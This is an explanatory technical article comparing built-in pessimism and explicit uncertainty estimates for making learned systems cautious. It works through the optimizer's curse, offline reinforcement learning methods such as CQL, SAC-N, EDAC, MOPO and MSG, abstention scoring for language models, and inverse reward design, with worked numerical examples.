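# Built-in pessimism and explicit uncertainty estimates as ways to make AI systems cautious

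## What are the two ways to make a learned system cautious?

Built-in pessimism and explicit uncertainty estimates are two ways to make a machine-learning system act carefully in situations its training data cover poorly. With built-in pessimism, the training objective pushes the system's values or outputs toward a safe default without calculating uncertainty. An explicit uncertainty estimate is a separate number for how unsure the system is, which a decision rule uses, for instance, to withhold an answer when confidence is too low. Both approaches occur in reinforcement learning from recorded data, classifiers that may decline to classify, language models that may reply "I don't know", and learned reward models used to train other models.

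### Errors on unfamiliar inputs

Training fits a model to a set of examples, and the usual guarantees about its accuracy apply only to new inputs from the same source. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, a pencil sketch is OOD for a classifier trained on photographs. The classifier still produces an output for the sketch, even though its training did not determine what that output should be.

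Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found on eight datasets of images and text that a network's outputs moved closer to a constant as its inputs became less familiar. This contrasts with the common view that neural networks make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs. They measured unfamiliarity by how well a small separate model could tell test inputs from training inputs. The constant is the output that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the patterns in the network's weights, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the network's fixed internal constants dominate the result. The tendency has exceptions, including adversarial inputs crafted to fool the network,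 and Kang and colleagues had no complete account of when to rely on it.

Falling back on a constant is safe only if the constant is itself a safe prediction. A crop model that reverts to the average yield when it receives data from a flooded field still badly overestimates the yield, which is the more dangerous direction for an error.

### The optimizer's curse

Another problem arises when a system chooses among options by their estimated value. Suppose each estimate has a random error and is as likely to be too high as too low. The option with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because it was overestimated, so its true value tends to be lower than the estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that selection alone produces it, even when the estimates are unbiased.

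In their illustration, three options are each truly worth 0, and each estimate varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will on average expect 0.85 but get 0. With thirty options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, though by less than the original paper suggested. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a faulty column of simulation results. The expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22 when the true values lie 1.0 apart, and 0.21 rather than 0.05 when they lie 2.0 apart. At the wider spacing, the chooser finds the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates its value on average. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate toward the value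 expected beforehand, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. This requires a figure for the noise, so it is an early example of using explicit uncertainty estimates.

An accurate model gives less protection than one might hope. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, where the aim is to raise employment, and rigged the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard way of evaluating such a scheme uses a predictive model to fill in what would have happened under other assignments. It reported gains of around 60%, about as large as the 22% to 75% that published studies of the real problem had reported. (The real gains need not be spurious; one of the groups behind those studies has since established gains by a method that does without the predictive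 model.)

Flexible models have to smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, and smoothing distorts those predictions where data are thin. The distortion is small when averaged over the historical cases, so the model can pass tests of accuracy, stability and calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies). Optimization then moves decisions toward the cases where the distortion makes outcomes look better than they are. Bastani and colleagues prove that these false gains can be arbitrarily large even when researchers choose the policy using one half of the data and evaluate it on the other. A good score on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a model will be reliable when its predictions are used as a target for optimization.

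### Learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning combines both problems, and researchers have worked out the two kinds of caution in the most mathematical detail there. In reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act from rewards. At each step it is in some state (a patient's symptoms, say), takes an action (a treatment) and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the estimated total future reward of taking that action there and following the policy afterward. If the Q-values were exact, the system could act well by taking the action with the highest one.

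Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) learns only from a fixed record of past behavior, which suits medicine or driving, where a bad trial can hurt someone. The behavior policy is the way of acting that produced the record, such as the prescribing habits of the doctors in a hospital's files. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the central difficulty as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the behavior policy, a new policy has to act differently in some situations, and the record has little or no data on what happens when it does.

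The damage spreads through the way Q-values are learned. The training target for an action is the recorded reward plus the estimated Q-value of whatever the new policy would do next:

target = reward + γ × Q(next state, next action)

Here γ is a discount slightly below 1. The new policy chooses the next action, which may be one that nobody ever took in that state, in which case its Q-value is a guess. If the guess is too high, the policy learns to prefer that action. The error also enters the target for the previous step and spreads to earlier steps in the same way. An agent that could experiment would try the action, collect a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent has no way to do this. Levine and colleagues show the effect in a simulated running robot, whose performance improved at first and then fell sharply as training went on. A larger record did not generally prevent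 the fall.

Mistakes also lead a policy into states that the record does not cover. Suppose a system imitates a perfect expert on a 100-step task and makes a mistake one time in a thousand in familiar states. One mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state, where more follow, so the best available bound on expected mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. Ignoring a constant, the bound here is 100² × 0.001, or 10. If the system can collect correct answers in the states it reaches, the bound grows only in proportion to the task's length and comes to 0.1.

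An offline learner is uncertain because its data is limited. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. (The next toss of a fair coin is also uncertain, but recording more tosses won't help predict it.) As a rule of thumb, *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) takes epistemic uncertainty to shrink with the square root of the number of records, so four times the data halves it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a simple example of what happens when a learner ignores this uncertainty. Among several slot-machine arms, one with very few recorded pulls may have the best average by luck, and a learner that compares only averages will choose it over a good arm with a long record.

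### Two questions that separate the routes

Methods for making a learned system cautious fall into three classes. Some compute no numerical estimate of uncertainty, some use such an estimate during training, and some use one while the system runs.

| Class | Uncertainty figure | When it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in pessimism | None | Does not apply | Conservative Q-learning |
| Explicit estimate used in training | Computed | During training; its effect is then fixed in the weights | A policy trained on Q-values minus the disagreement of several models |
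| Explicit estimate used at run time | Computed | Each time the system runs | A confidence filter on a language model's answers |

Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the training objective that lowers high Q-values for actions the recorded data does not support. Levine and colleagues note that the effect resembles subtracting an uncertainty term, although the method never estimates one.

Kang and colleagues built caution into a classifier differently, by training it to predict a reward for each possible choice: +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a network that ignores its input should predict 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. Outputs drift toward these constant values on unfamiliar inputs, so declining becomes the highest-scoring choice without any added mechanism.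 This method is close to using an explicit uncertainty estimate, because the predicted reward for a class rises with the probability that the class is correct, and a designer could calculate a confidence from it. But the system picks the choice with the highest predicted reward without calculating a separate confidence.

At the opposite end, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter as a baseline. A language model first answers a question. The same model is then prompted to judge whether the answer is correct, and the filter compares its scores for "True" and "False". A formula fitted on 500 separate questions converts the comparison into a probability, and the user gets the answer only if that probability exceeds a threshold. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, and an operator can move the threshold at any time without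 retraining.

Some systems belong to a mixed class. A developer may train an ensemble, meaning several models for the same task, and use their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. The developer then subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from each Q-value and trains a policy on the results. This counts as an explicit estimate because a rule used a calculated uncertainty value during training. But the trained policy acts without the ensemble, so nobody can adjust its caution afterward, and uncertainty isn't recalculated for new states.

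Some methods use an uncertainty estimate without calculating it as a separate number. A popular technique trains two Q-networks and always uses the lower of their two values. Che points out that the lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. With estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the lower value is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Half the gap is a rough measure of how much the networks disagree, so this technique also belongs with the explicit estimates.

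Abstention training teaches a model to decide for itself when to say "I don't know". It is built-in pessimism if developers only reward or penalize the model's replies. It combines built-in pessimism with explicit uncertainty estimates if developers first score the model's confidence on each question and then write "I don't know" as the training answer wherever the score is low.

### Abstention and the threshold rule

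Abstention means declining to answer or predict. For a system that may abstain, coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 400 and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 40% and its selective risk is 10%.

Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone. A system can usually lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest questions, so to compare two systems fairly, evaluators set both to answer the same share of inputs (matched coverage) and then compare their selective risks. They can also combine the two numbers into one score by assigning a penalty to errors.

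Terven and colleagues use such a score. Let τ (tau) be a number between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, an error costs τ, and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p × (1 − τ) − (1 − p) × τ = p − τ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score only when p is greater than τ. The threshold τ is both the penalty for an error and the confidence the system should require before answering.

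If τ = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and an error scores −0.85, so one error cancels between five and six correct answers. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05 and is worth giving. At 80%, the expected score is −0.05 and silence is better. The system with 400 answers and 40 errors scores 360 × 0.15 − 40 × 0.85 = 20 points, or 0.02 per question. A system that answers 600 questions and gets 120 wrong gives more correct answers, 480 against 360, but scores −30 points, which is worse than the zero it would have scored by answering nothing.

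Many tests score an error the same as an abstention. This is equivalent to setting τ = 0, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Kang and colleagues chose rewards of +1, −4 and 0, which are five times 0.2, −0.8 and 0 and therefore correspond to τ = 0.8.

Both routes can use this rule. As a training reward, it favors abstention on doubtful questions without anyone computing p. When the rule is used as a filter, it needs an estimate of p for every answer and works only as well as that estimate. Terven and colleagues stress that the score provides an incentive but can't ensure that the model has access to its true chance of success.

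### A two-action example

A small case makes it possible to compare methods by hand. It has one state and one decision between two actions, and the record contains only past choices and their rewards.

| Action | Share of the records | Average recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5 |
| B | 10% | 0.7 |

The behavior policy thus chose A nine times out of ten. The averages are calculated from the recorded rewards, and the true average reward of each action is unknown. We can't tell the size of the record from the shares, so B's average may come from a single trial or a hundred thousand. A learner that uses only the averages picks B.

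### Reliability, over-caution and exploitability

A method is reliable to the extent that it makes the system cautious where it would otherwise make mistakes, especially on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ from its training data. A confidence score can be well calibrated on familiar questions and still be unreliable when the questions change.

A system is over-cautious when it declines or avoids things it would have done well. At the extreme, a model that abstains on every question makes no errors but is useless. Levine and colleagues warn that built-in pessimism can cause over-caution in offline RL, because on a small dataset the conservative penalty can undervalue actions that are just underrepresented in the data.

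Exploitability is how easily an optimization process can find cases where the caution is missing and the true outcome is bad. The process may be further training, a search through many candidate answers, or a person crafting inputs. The optimizer's curse also applies to uncertainty estimates, because they contain errors. A system that subtracts estimated uncertainty from each option's value and picks the highest result will favor options whose uncertainty it underestimates.

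Levine and colleagues explain in similar terms why a method that works for exploration may fail offline. An agent that uses uncertainty to decide what to try next can tolerate an estimate that makes many bad options look promising, because it learns they are bad by trying them. An offline learner can't try them, so its uncertainty estimate has to track how far each Q-value can be trusted. The policy learns little if the estimate is too high everywhere, and it shifts toward actions missing from its training data where the estimate is too low.

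## How does a system estimate its uncertainty and act on it?

The simplest way to estimate uncertainty is to count records. The random error in an average of n rewards shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a learner can subtract a multiple of 1/√n from each action's average reward and choose the action with the highest result. An estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty is called a lower confidence bound (LCB), and the true value will probably exceed it.

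In the two-action example, action A averages 0.5 over 90% of the records and action B averages 0.7 over the other 10%. A penalty of exactly 1/√n gives these results for a small record and a large one:

| Size of the record | LCB of A | LCB of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 − 1/√9 = 0.17 | 0.7 − 1/√1 = −0.30 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.5 − 1/√900 = 0.47 | 0.7 − 1/√100 = 0.60 | B |

With 10 records, B has been tried only once, and the penalty wipes out its lead. With 1,000 records, B has been tried 100 times and keeps its lead. The learner switches to B at about 111 records. Doubling the penalty would raise that number to about 444, so the multiple determines how much evidence the learner needs before it departs from the behavior policy.

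### Why ensembles disagree on unfamiliar actions

Counting works only if the same situation recurs. A robot whose joint angles vary continuously almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. Many offline RL methods therefore train an ensemble of Q-networks and use the spread of their value estimates to measure uncertainty.

The networks usually share one design and one set of data, and differ only in their random starting weights. Training pushes every network toward the target value for each recorded action, so their values for those actions converge. An action missing from the record has no target. Each network's value for it depends on the starting weights and on how that network happens to extend the pattern it learned. Suppose five networks give these values for two actions in the same state:

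| Action | Values from the five networks | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Unrecorded | 0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

A policy that ranks actions by the mean picks the unrecorded action, while one that ranks them by the lower confidence bound (LCB) picks the recorded action. If all five networks had scored the unrecorded action at about 0.70, the LCB would have favored it. An ensemble can therefore let an agent take unrecorded actions when the networks give them similar scores, which a blanket penalty on such actions would prevent.

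An ensemble's spread can't replace a count, however, because an ensemble trained on identical data detects gaps in the data but largely misses noise in it. In the 10-record version of the two-action example, every network can fit B's single reward of 0.7, so the spread is close to 0 and the learner picks B. Training each network on a different random resample of the records would help somewhat, because about 35% of the resamples would leave out B's only trial, and the networks trained on them would have no evidence about B. Resampling doesn't help with errors that all the networks share, because networks of the same design can extend a pattern in the same wrong direction.

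### SAC-N: taking the lowest of many estimates

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, used an ensemble without calculating a standard deviation at all. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains Q-networks alongside a policy. SAC already used the lower of two Q-values as a guard against overestimation. Their version, SAC-N, trains N networks and uses the lowest of the N values. Leaving out a small bonus that SAC gives for random behavior, the training target is

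target = reward + γ × lowest of the N Q-values for the next action

All N networks train toward this one target, and the policy learns to choose actions whose lowest Q-value is high. In the table above, the lowest values are 0.49 for the recorded action and 0.20 for the unrecorded one, so SAC-N also picks the recorded action.

Taking the minimum amounts to using an LCB. If the N values are independent draws from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest of them is on average about

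m − c × σ, where c = Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into the number of standard deviations that marks it off. The formula gives c ≈ 0.6 for 2 networks, 1.6 for 10 and 3.0 for 500. This is the reverse of the optimizer's curse, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Adding networks therefore makes the system more cautious, but inefficiently, since going from 10 networks to 500 only about doubles the penalty.

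An and colleagues tested whether the penalty is larger for unfamiliar actions. They trained 10 networks on a record of a simulated running robot and measured the gap between the ensemble's mean and minimum estimates. Throughout training, the gap was much larger for random actions than for actions from the behavior policy, and this difference grew with the number of networks.

### EDAC: making the networks differ

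On some tasks SAC-N needed hundreds of networks, such as the 200 to 500 that An and colleagues used for a simulated one-legged hopper. They traced the need for so many networks to the networks' gradients, which describe how each network's value estimate changes with the action. When the gradients point in similar directions, the networks give similar estimates for some unfamiliar actions without good reason.

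Suppose an action consists of two numbers, and two networks both assign a value of 0.5 to a recorded action. Near that action, both networks' values rise by 0.8 per unit of the first number. Per unit of the second number, the first network's value rises by 0.6, while the other's falls by 0.6.

| Change to the recorded action | Network 1 | Network 2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 to the second number | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
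| Add 0.5 to the first number | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Neither new action is in the record. The networks give different values for the one in the upper row, so taking the minimum penalizes it. They all give the one in the lower row a value of 0.9, so it isn't penalized, and the policy will move toward it. An and colleagues proved more generally that if every pair of gradients is nearly parallel, the Q-values barely vary across the networks in at least one direction, and actions in that direction aren't penalized. Adding networks helps only if some of them happen to have gradients that aren't nearly parallel to the others.

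Ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC) trains several networks to estimate an action's value and adds a penalty when their gradients at recorded actions are similar. The networks still have to match the target at the recorded action, but their estimates diverge as the action moves away from it. On hopper data from a mediocre policy, the policy trained with 50 networks scored 7.3 without the penalty and 101.6 with it, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert.

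The term can also be too strong. Raising its weight from 1 to 5 cut the score on another hopper record from 101.0 to 20.6. An and colleagues wanted to increase the variation in whichever direction had the least, but they increased the total variation as a proxy because it takes less computation. In principle, the gradients could split into two opposite groups, which would satisfy the term but leave some directions unpenalized.

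An and colleagues tried a more obvious fix, rewarding the networks for giving different values to recorded actions, but it failed. On data recorded from an expert two-legged walker, the strongest version gave values with a standard deviation of 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, and the policy earned a return of 368. EDAC's standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and its policy earned 5,236. A useful uncertainty estimate has to be low on familiar actions as well as high on unfamiliar ones, because a penalty on all actions gives the policy little reason to prefer familiar ones.

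### MOPO: uncertainty about how the world behaves

An ensemble can also model the environment. A world model predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, and an agent can then practice on imagined experience. The danger is that the policy will find places where the model is wrong in its favor. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, responded by lowering the imagined reward wherever the model is uncertain:

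penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × u(state, action)

Here u is the uncertainty estimate and λ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, each imagined run starts from a recorded state, and one of the models is picked at random for each step. The system subtracts the penalty from the reward and passes the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

People often describe u as the disagreement among the world models, but the main version of MOPO uses something else. Each model predicts a standard deviation along with its prediction, and u is the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble reports. Yu and colleagues tested disagreement as an alternative. On two standard tasks it did about as well. They also built two tasks that required leaving the record: a simulated cheetah had to jump after learning from data on running, and a four-legged "ant" had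 to run at a 30-degree angle after learning from data on running straight ahead. The average returns were:

| Penalty | Cheetah jump | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement among models | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | −981 | 19 |
| Best single run in the record | 1,809 | 2,312 |

Both penalties made a large difference, and on the jumping task both took the agent far beyond anything in its data. A penalty based on the model's true error, which only the simulator could supply, did no better on the jump (3,819). The ant did fairly well when the required angle rose to 45 degrees, but it failed at 60 and 90.

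MOPO guarantees that the policy's penalized return can't exceed its real return, provided that u is never smaller than the model's true error, measured in a suitable way. The learned policy's real return is therefore at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the total uncertainty the other policy would meet. The behavior policy stays in familiar situations and meets little uncertainty, so the learned policy should at least roughly match it.

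But nobody knows the true error, and the standard deviation that MOPO uses comes with no such guarantee. On a hopper dataset that mixed expert and mediocre behavior, simple imitation scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the dataset contains expert behavior.

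In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how well such estimates track a model's real errors. They trained world models on one record and tested them on records from other policies. For a harder test, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed those policies' imagined actions in the true simulator. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the estimate ranked the errors in exactly the right order.

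| Estimate | Cheetah, other records | Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other records | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's largest standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The whole-ensemble estimate combines the noise each model predicts with the disagreement between models, and it did slightly better throughout. Both estimates became clearly less accurate for the cheetah, but not for the hopper, on actions that an optimizer had selected. Those are the actions where a penalty matters most.

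Lu and colleagues also found that the better penalties can indicate high certainty on data far from the record, because they track the model's error more closely than how unfamiliar the data is. This is harmless where the model is right, but it would be dangerous if the networks all fell back on the same wrong constant, as Kang and colleagues' results suggest they might. The networks would then disagree less as the inputs became less familiar.

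The same subtraction works for any learned score, and *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) applied it to the reward models used to train language models.

### MSG: when a penalty becomes a bonus

SAC-N and EDAC give all their networks the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that this common design can reverse the intended effect and make some values too high. They compared two ways of training an ensemble:

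- Shared targets: every network trains toward reward + γ × (mean − standard deviation of all the networks' values for the next action).
- Independent targets: each network trains toward reward + γ × its own value for the next action.

In both cases, the policy ends up using the mean minus the standard deviation, but shared targets also subtract the standard deviation at every step of training.

The trouble arises because of how networks generalize, since lowering the target for one action can raise the prediction for another. A straight line through two points, at x = 1 and x = 2, shows how this happens. Its height at x = 3 is twice the second point's height minus the first's. If pessimism lowers the first point by 0.5 and the second by 0.1, the height at x = 3 changes by 2 × (−0.1) + 0.5 = +0.3. The final subtraction of the networks' standard deviation cancels this increase only if the standard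 deviation at x = 3 is at least 0.3. If it is 0.2, the "pessimistic" value is 0.1 higher than it would have been with no pessimism.

Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the general formulas for infinitely wide networks, whose training mathematicians can describe exactly. Let C be a table of how far the prediction for each next action moves when the target for each recorded action rises by 1. Let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, which adds up these effects over many rounds of training. Finally, let X be the part of a network's prediction left over from its random starting weights. After many rounds, the penalties are

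independent targets: √(average of (B × X)²)

shared targets: B × √(average of X²)

The averages run over the ensemble. The first penalty is a standard deviation, so it can't be negative. In the second, B multiplies the standard deviations after they have lost their signs, and B can contain negative numbers. A negative penalty is a bonus. (Both formulas assume that training settles down rather than diverging.)

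Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether this happens outside the theory by running 1,000 simulations with linear models, which follow the same formulas. Each simulation used a random record of five runs of five steps. Even after they excluded simulations in which the values would diverge, 221 produced a bonus for at least one action.

Independent targets also have the advantage that each network passes its own estimates back from later states to earlier ones. In a second test, an agent moved along a line from −1 to 1 toward a reward at the right end, and the data had a gap between −0.33 and 0.33. Value estimates should be uncertain to the left of the gap, since the agent has to cross it to reach the reward, but not to the right. Independent targets produced this pattern. Shared targets also gave reasonable lower bounds here, so their flaw doesn't appear in every problem. One weakness of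 the theory is that its formulas assume infinitely wide networks, yet the spread nearly vanished as the networks approached that limit. The useful pattern appeared in networks of ordinary size and in wide networks whose weights were scaled differently.

Ghasemipour and colleagues built Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG) on independent targets. The policy maximizes the mean minus four or eight standard deviations, a heavier penalty than SAC-N reaches with 500 networks. They tested MSG on the "maze2d" and "antmaze" mazes from D4RL, a public collection of offline RL data. In antmaze, a four-legged robot must travel from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner, and it earns a reward only near the goal. The robot follows arbitrary paths in the recorded runs, so the agent has to join pieces of different runs. They compared MSG with conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning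 (IQL), which learns values only from recorded actions.

| Task | CQL | IQL | MSG, 64 networks | MSG, 4 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d, small | 5.7 | – | 101.1 | 68.8 |
| maze2d, medium | 5.0 | – | 57.0 | 53.2 |
| maze2d, large | 12.5 | – | 159.3 | 59.2 |
| antmaze, small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| antmaze, small, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 81.8 | 76.6 |
| antmaze, medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 89.6 | 83.0 |
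| antmaze, medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 88.6 | 83.0 |
| antmaze, large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 72.6 | 46.8 |
| antmaze, large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 71.4 | 58.2 |

"Play" and "diverse" are two ways of collecting the data. Among the antmaze tasks, MSG's lead is widest in the large mazes, where 64 networks also clearly outperform four. MSG's settings were chosen separately for each task, which inflates its scores somewhat. The CQL and IQL figures come from earlier papers, and Ghasemipour and colleagues could not reproduce CQL's antmaze results despite extensive tuning.

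These scores don't reflect the uncertainty estimate alone, because MSG can also include a term modeled on CQL, which is built-in pessimism. The chosen settings used this term on seven of the nine tasks with 64 networks and on all nine with four networks. On the large "play" antmaze, however, MSG scored 72.6 without it. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the term can be necessary when the record is narrow, for instance when it contains only expert behavior. An ensemble predicts a range of values for unseen actions from the data it has, and a record with no bad actions gives it little basis for those predictions. The term also helped with robots such as the hopper, where small deviations can have large effects.

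The direct comparison of targets is the strongest evidence for the theory, because the code for the two designs differs by only two lines. On the medium and large antmazes, shared targets failed completely, whether there were four networks or 64. The same was true when the shared target used the minimum, as SAC-N does.

Results on D4RL's locomotion tasks were more mixed. Shared targets with a subtracted standard deviation did worse there than a single network. The shared minimum matched MSG with four networks in the paper's main text, although its appendix is less favorable. With 64 networks, the shared minimum did much worse on seven of 12 datasets, while MSG's performance held steady. But An and colleagues got strong results on locomotion with a shared minimum. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that locomotion data resemble demonstrations to imitate, which may explain why mistakes in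 the ensemble matter less there than in a maze.

Training 64 separate networks ran at 0.11 times the speed of training one, compared with 0.64 times for four. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three designs that needed less computation and had worked well for ordinary prediction.

| Design with 64 members | What the members share | Training speed relative to one network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Nothing | 0.11 |
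| Batch ensemble | Most weights, with small adjustments for each member | 0.29 |
| Multi-input, multi-output | Everything except the input and output layers | 0.61 |
| Multi-head | Everything except the output layer | 0.88 |

The batch ensemble was the best of the three on the locomotion tasks, but all three failed at most settings on the antmazes, whether they had four members or 64. This may be because members that share weights also share mistakes, so they agree on unfamiliar actions when they shouldn't.

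### Why an estimate needs a rule

All these methods subtract the uncertainty, but an agent that can experiment often adds it instead, because it learns by trying uncertain actions. In the two-action example with 10 records, adding 1/√n gives A a score of 0.83 and B a score of 1.70, so the agent picks B. A learner that calculates the uncertainty but compares only the averages also picks B, so it picks A only if it subtracts the uncertainty.

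Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* with a robot that was uncertain about its goal. A designer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target, prefer dirt paths and avoid grass. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. On a new map, 5% of the tiles are lava. A robot that follows the written reward literally has no reason to avoid the lava.

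Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The robot computes how well the behavior that the written reward produced on the test maps would score under each of many possible reward functions. No path on those maps touched lava, so a function that punishes lava heavily fits the evidence as well as one that ignores or rewards it, and the robot correctly ends up uncertain about lava.

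That uncertainty doesn't keep the robot off the lava. Suppose the possible rewards for a lava tile are −1, 0 and +1, all equally likely, and a shortcut across one such tile reduces the travel penalty by 0.5. The tile's expected reward is 0, so the shortcut is worth 0.5 more than the detour on average, and the robot takes it. Rohin Shah made this point in a comment on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain more generally that maximizing expected reward over many possible reward functions is the same as maximizing their average, which discards the uncertainty.

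They therefore added a rule that judges each path by the worst of the sampled reward functions. The shortcut is now worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 compared with the detour, so the robot takes the detour. In their experiments, this robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even with no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements per tile. Both robots did worse when a terrain classifier processed the measurements first, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

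Taking the worst case at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path, because each sampled reward function then has to represent only one hazard correctly. A worst-case rule also needs a reference point. A robot that assigns zero reward to its starting position under every reward function tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. If it instead assigns zero to the typical terrain of the test maps, it looks for familiar ground, and this version did best in the experiments. The designer therefore still has to choose a safe default, even with a good uncertainty estimate.

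The worst-case rule treats good surprises the same way as bad ones. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the robot that walks around lava would also walk around a pot of gold that its designer never mentioned.

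## How can caution be built in without an uncertainty estimate, and what is lost?

Ensembles make a learner cautious by measuring how far several estimates disagree. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead changes the loss that a Q-network learns from. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added one term to ordinary Q-learning, which took about 20 lines of code:

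loss = α × (average Q-value of penalized actions − average Q-value of recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared error of the recorded actions' Q-values)

The ordinary squared-error term measures how far each recorded action's Q-value is from its training target. The new term gets smaller when the penalized actions' Q-values fall and when the recorded actions' Q-values rise. The penalized actions come from a distribution μ (mu), which usually favors the same actions as the current policy, because the optimizer's curse is most likely to have inflated their Q-values. α sets the strength of the penalty. If μ matches the behavior policy, the two averages cancel, leaving ordinary Q-learning.

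### How far each value falls

For a learner that keeps a separate Q-value for every action, we can solve for the effect of one round of training. Let T be an action's target, μ its probability under the penalized distribution and β its share of the records. The part of the loss that involves this action's Q-value is

α × (μ − β) × Q + ½ × β × (Q − T)²

The squared error is multiplied by β because an action contributes to it only as often as it appears in the record. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

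α × (μ − β) + β × (Q − T) = 0

Q = T − α × (μ/β − 1)

Each value therefore falls by α(μ/β − 1). An action that is more common under μ than in the record loses value, and an action that is less common gains some. In the two-action example, with α = 0.1 and μ split evenly between the actions, the values are:

| Action | μ | β | μ/β − 1 | Average recorded reward | CQL value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
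| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.44 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

The learner picks A whether there are 10 records or 10 million, because the formula doesn't include the number of records. The lower confidence bound, by contrast, switched to B at about 111 records. Lowering α below 0.045 would make CQL pick B, but it would then do so even if B's average came from a single lucky trial. CQL uses an action's share of the records, so it can't distinguish a rare action that has been measured well from one that has barely been tried.

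Kumar and colleagues mostly used a version in which μ weights each action by the exponential of its current Q-value instead of evenly, so the penalty is largest for the actions that look best. In the example, the weights settle at 55% for A and 45% for B, and the values at 0.54 for A and 0.35 for B.

An action with no records has β = 0, so the squared error doesn't limit how low its value can fall. The theory avoids this case by assuming that every action has some chance of appearing. In a neural network, shared weights link the values of similar actions, which limits how far an unrecorded action's value can fall while the values of similar recorded actions stay near their targets.

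### What the lower-bound theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues proved different guarantees for two versions of the loss. In one version, the new term lowers the Q-values of the penalized actions without raising those of the recorded ones. Every Q-value then ends up at or below its true value if α is large enough. In the example, this version gives 0.44 for A and 0.20 for B.

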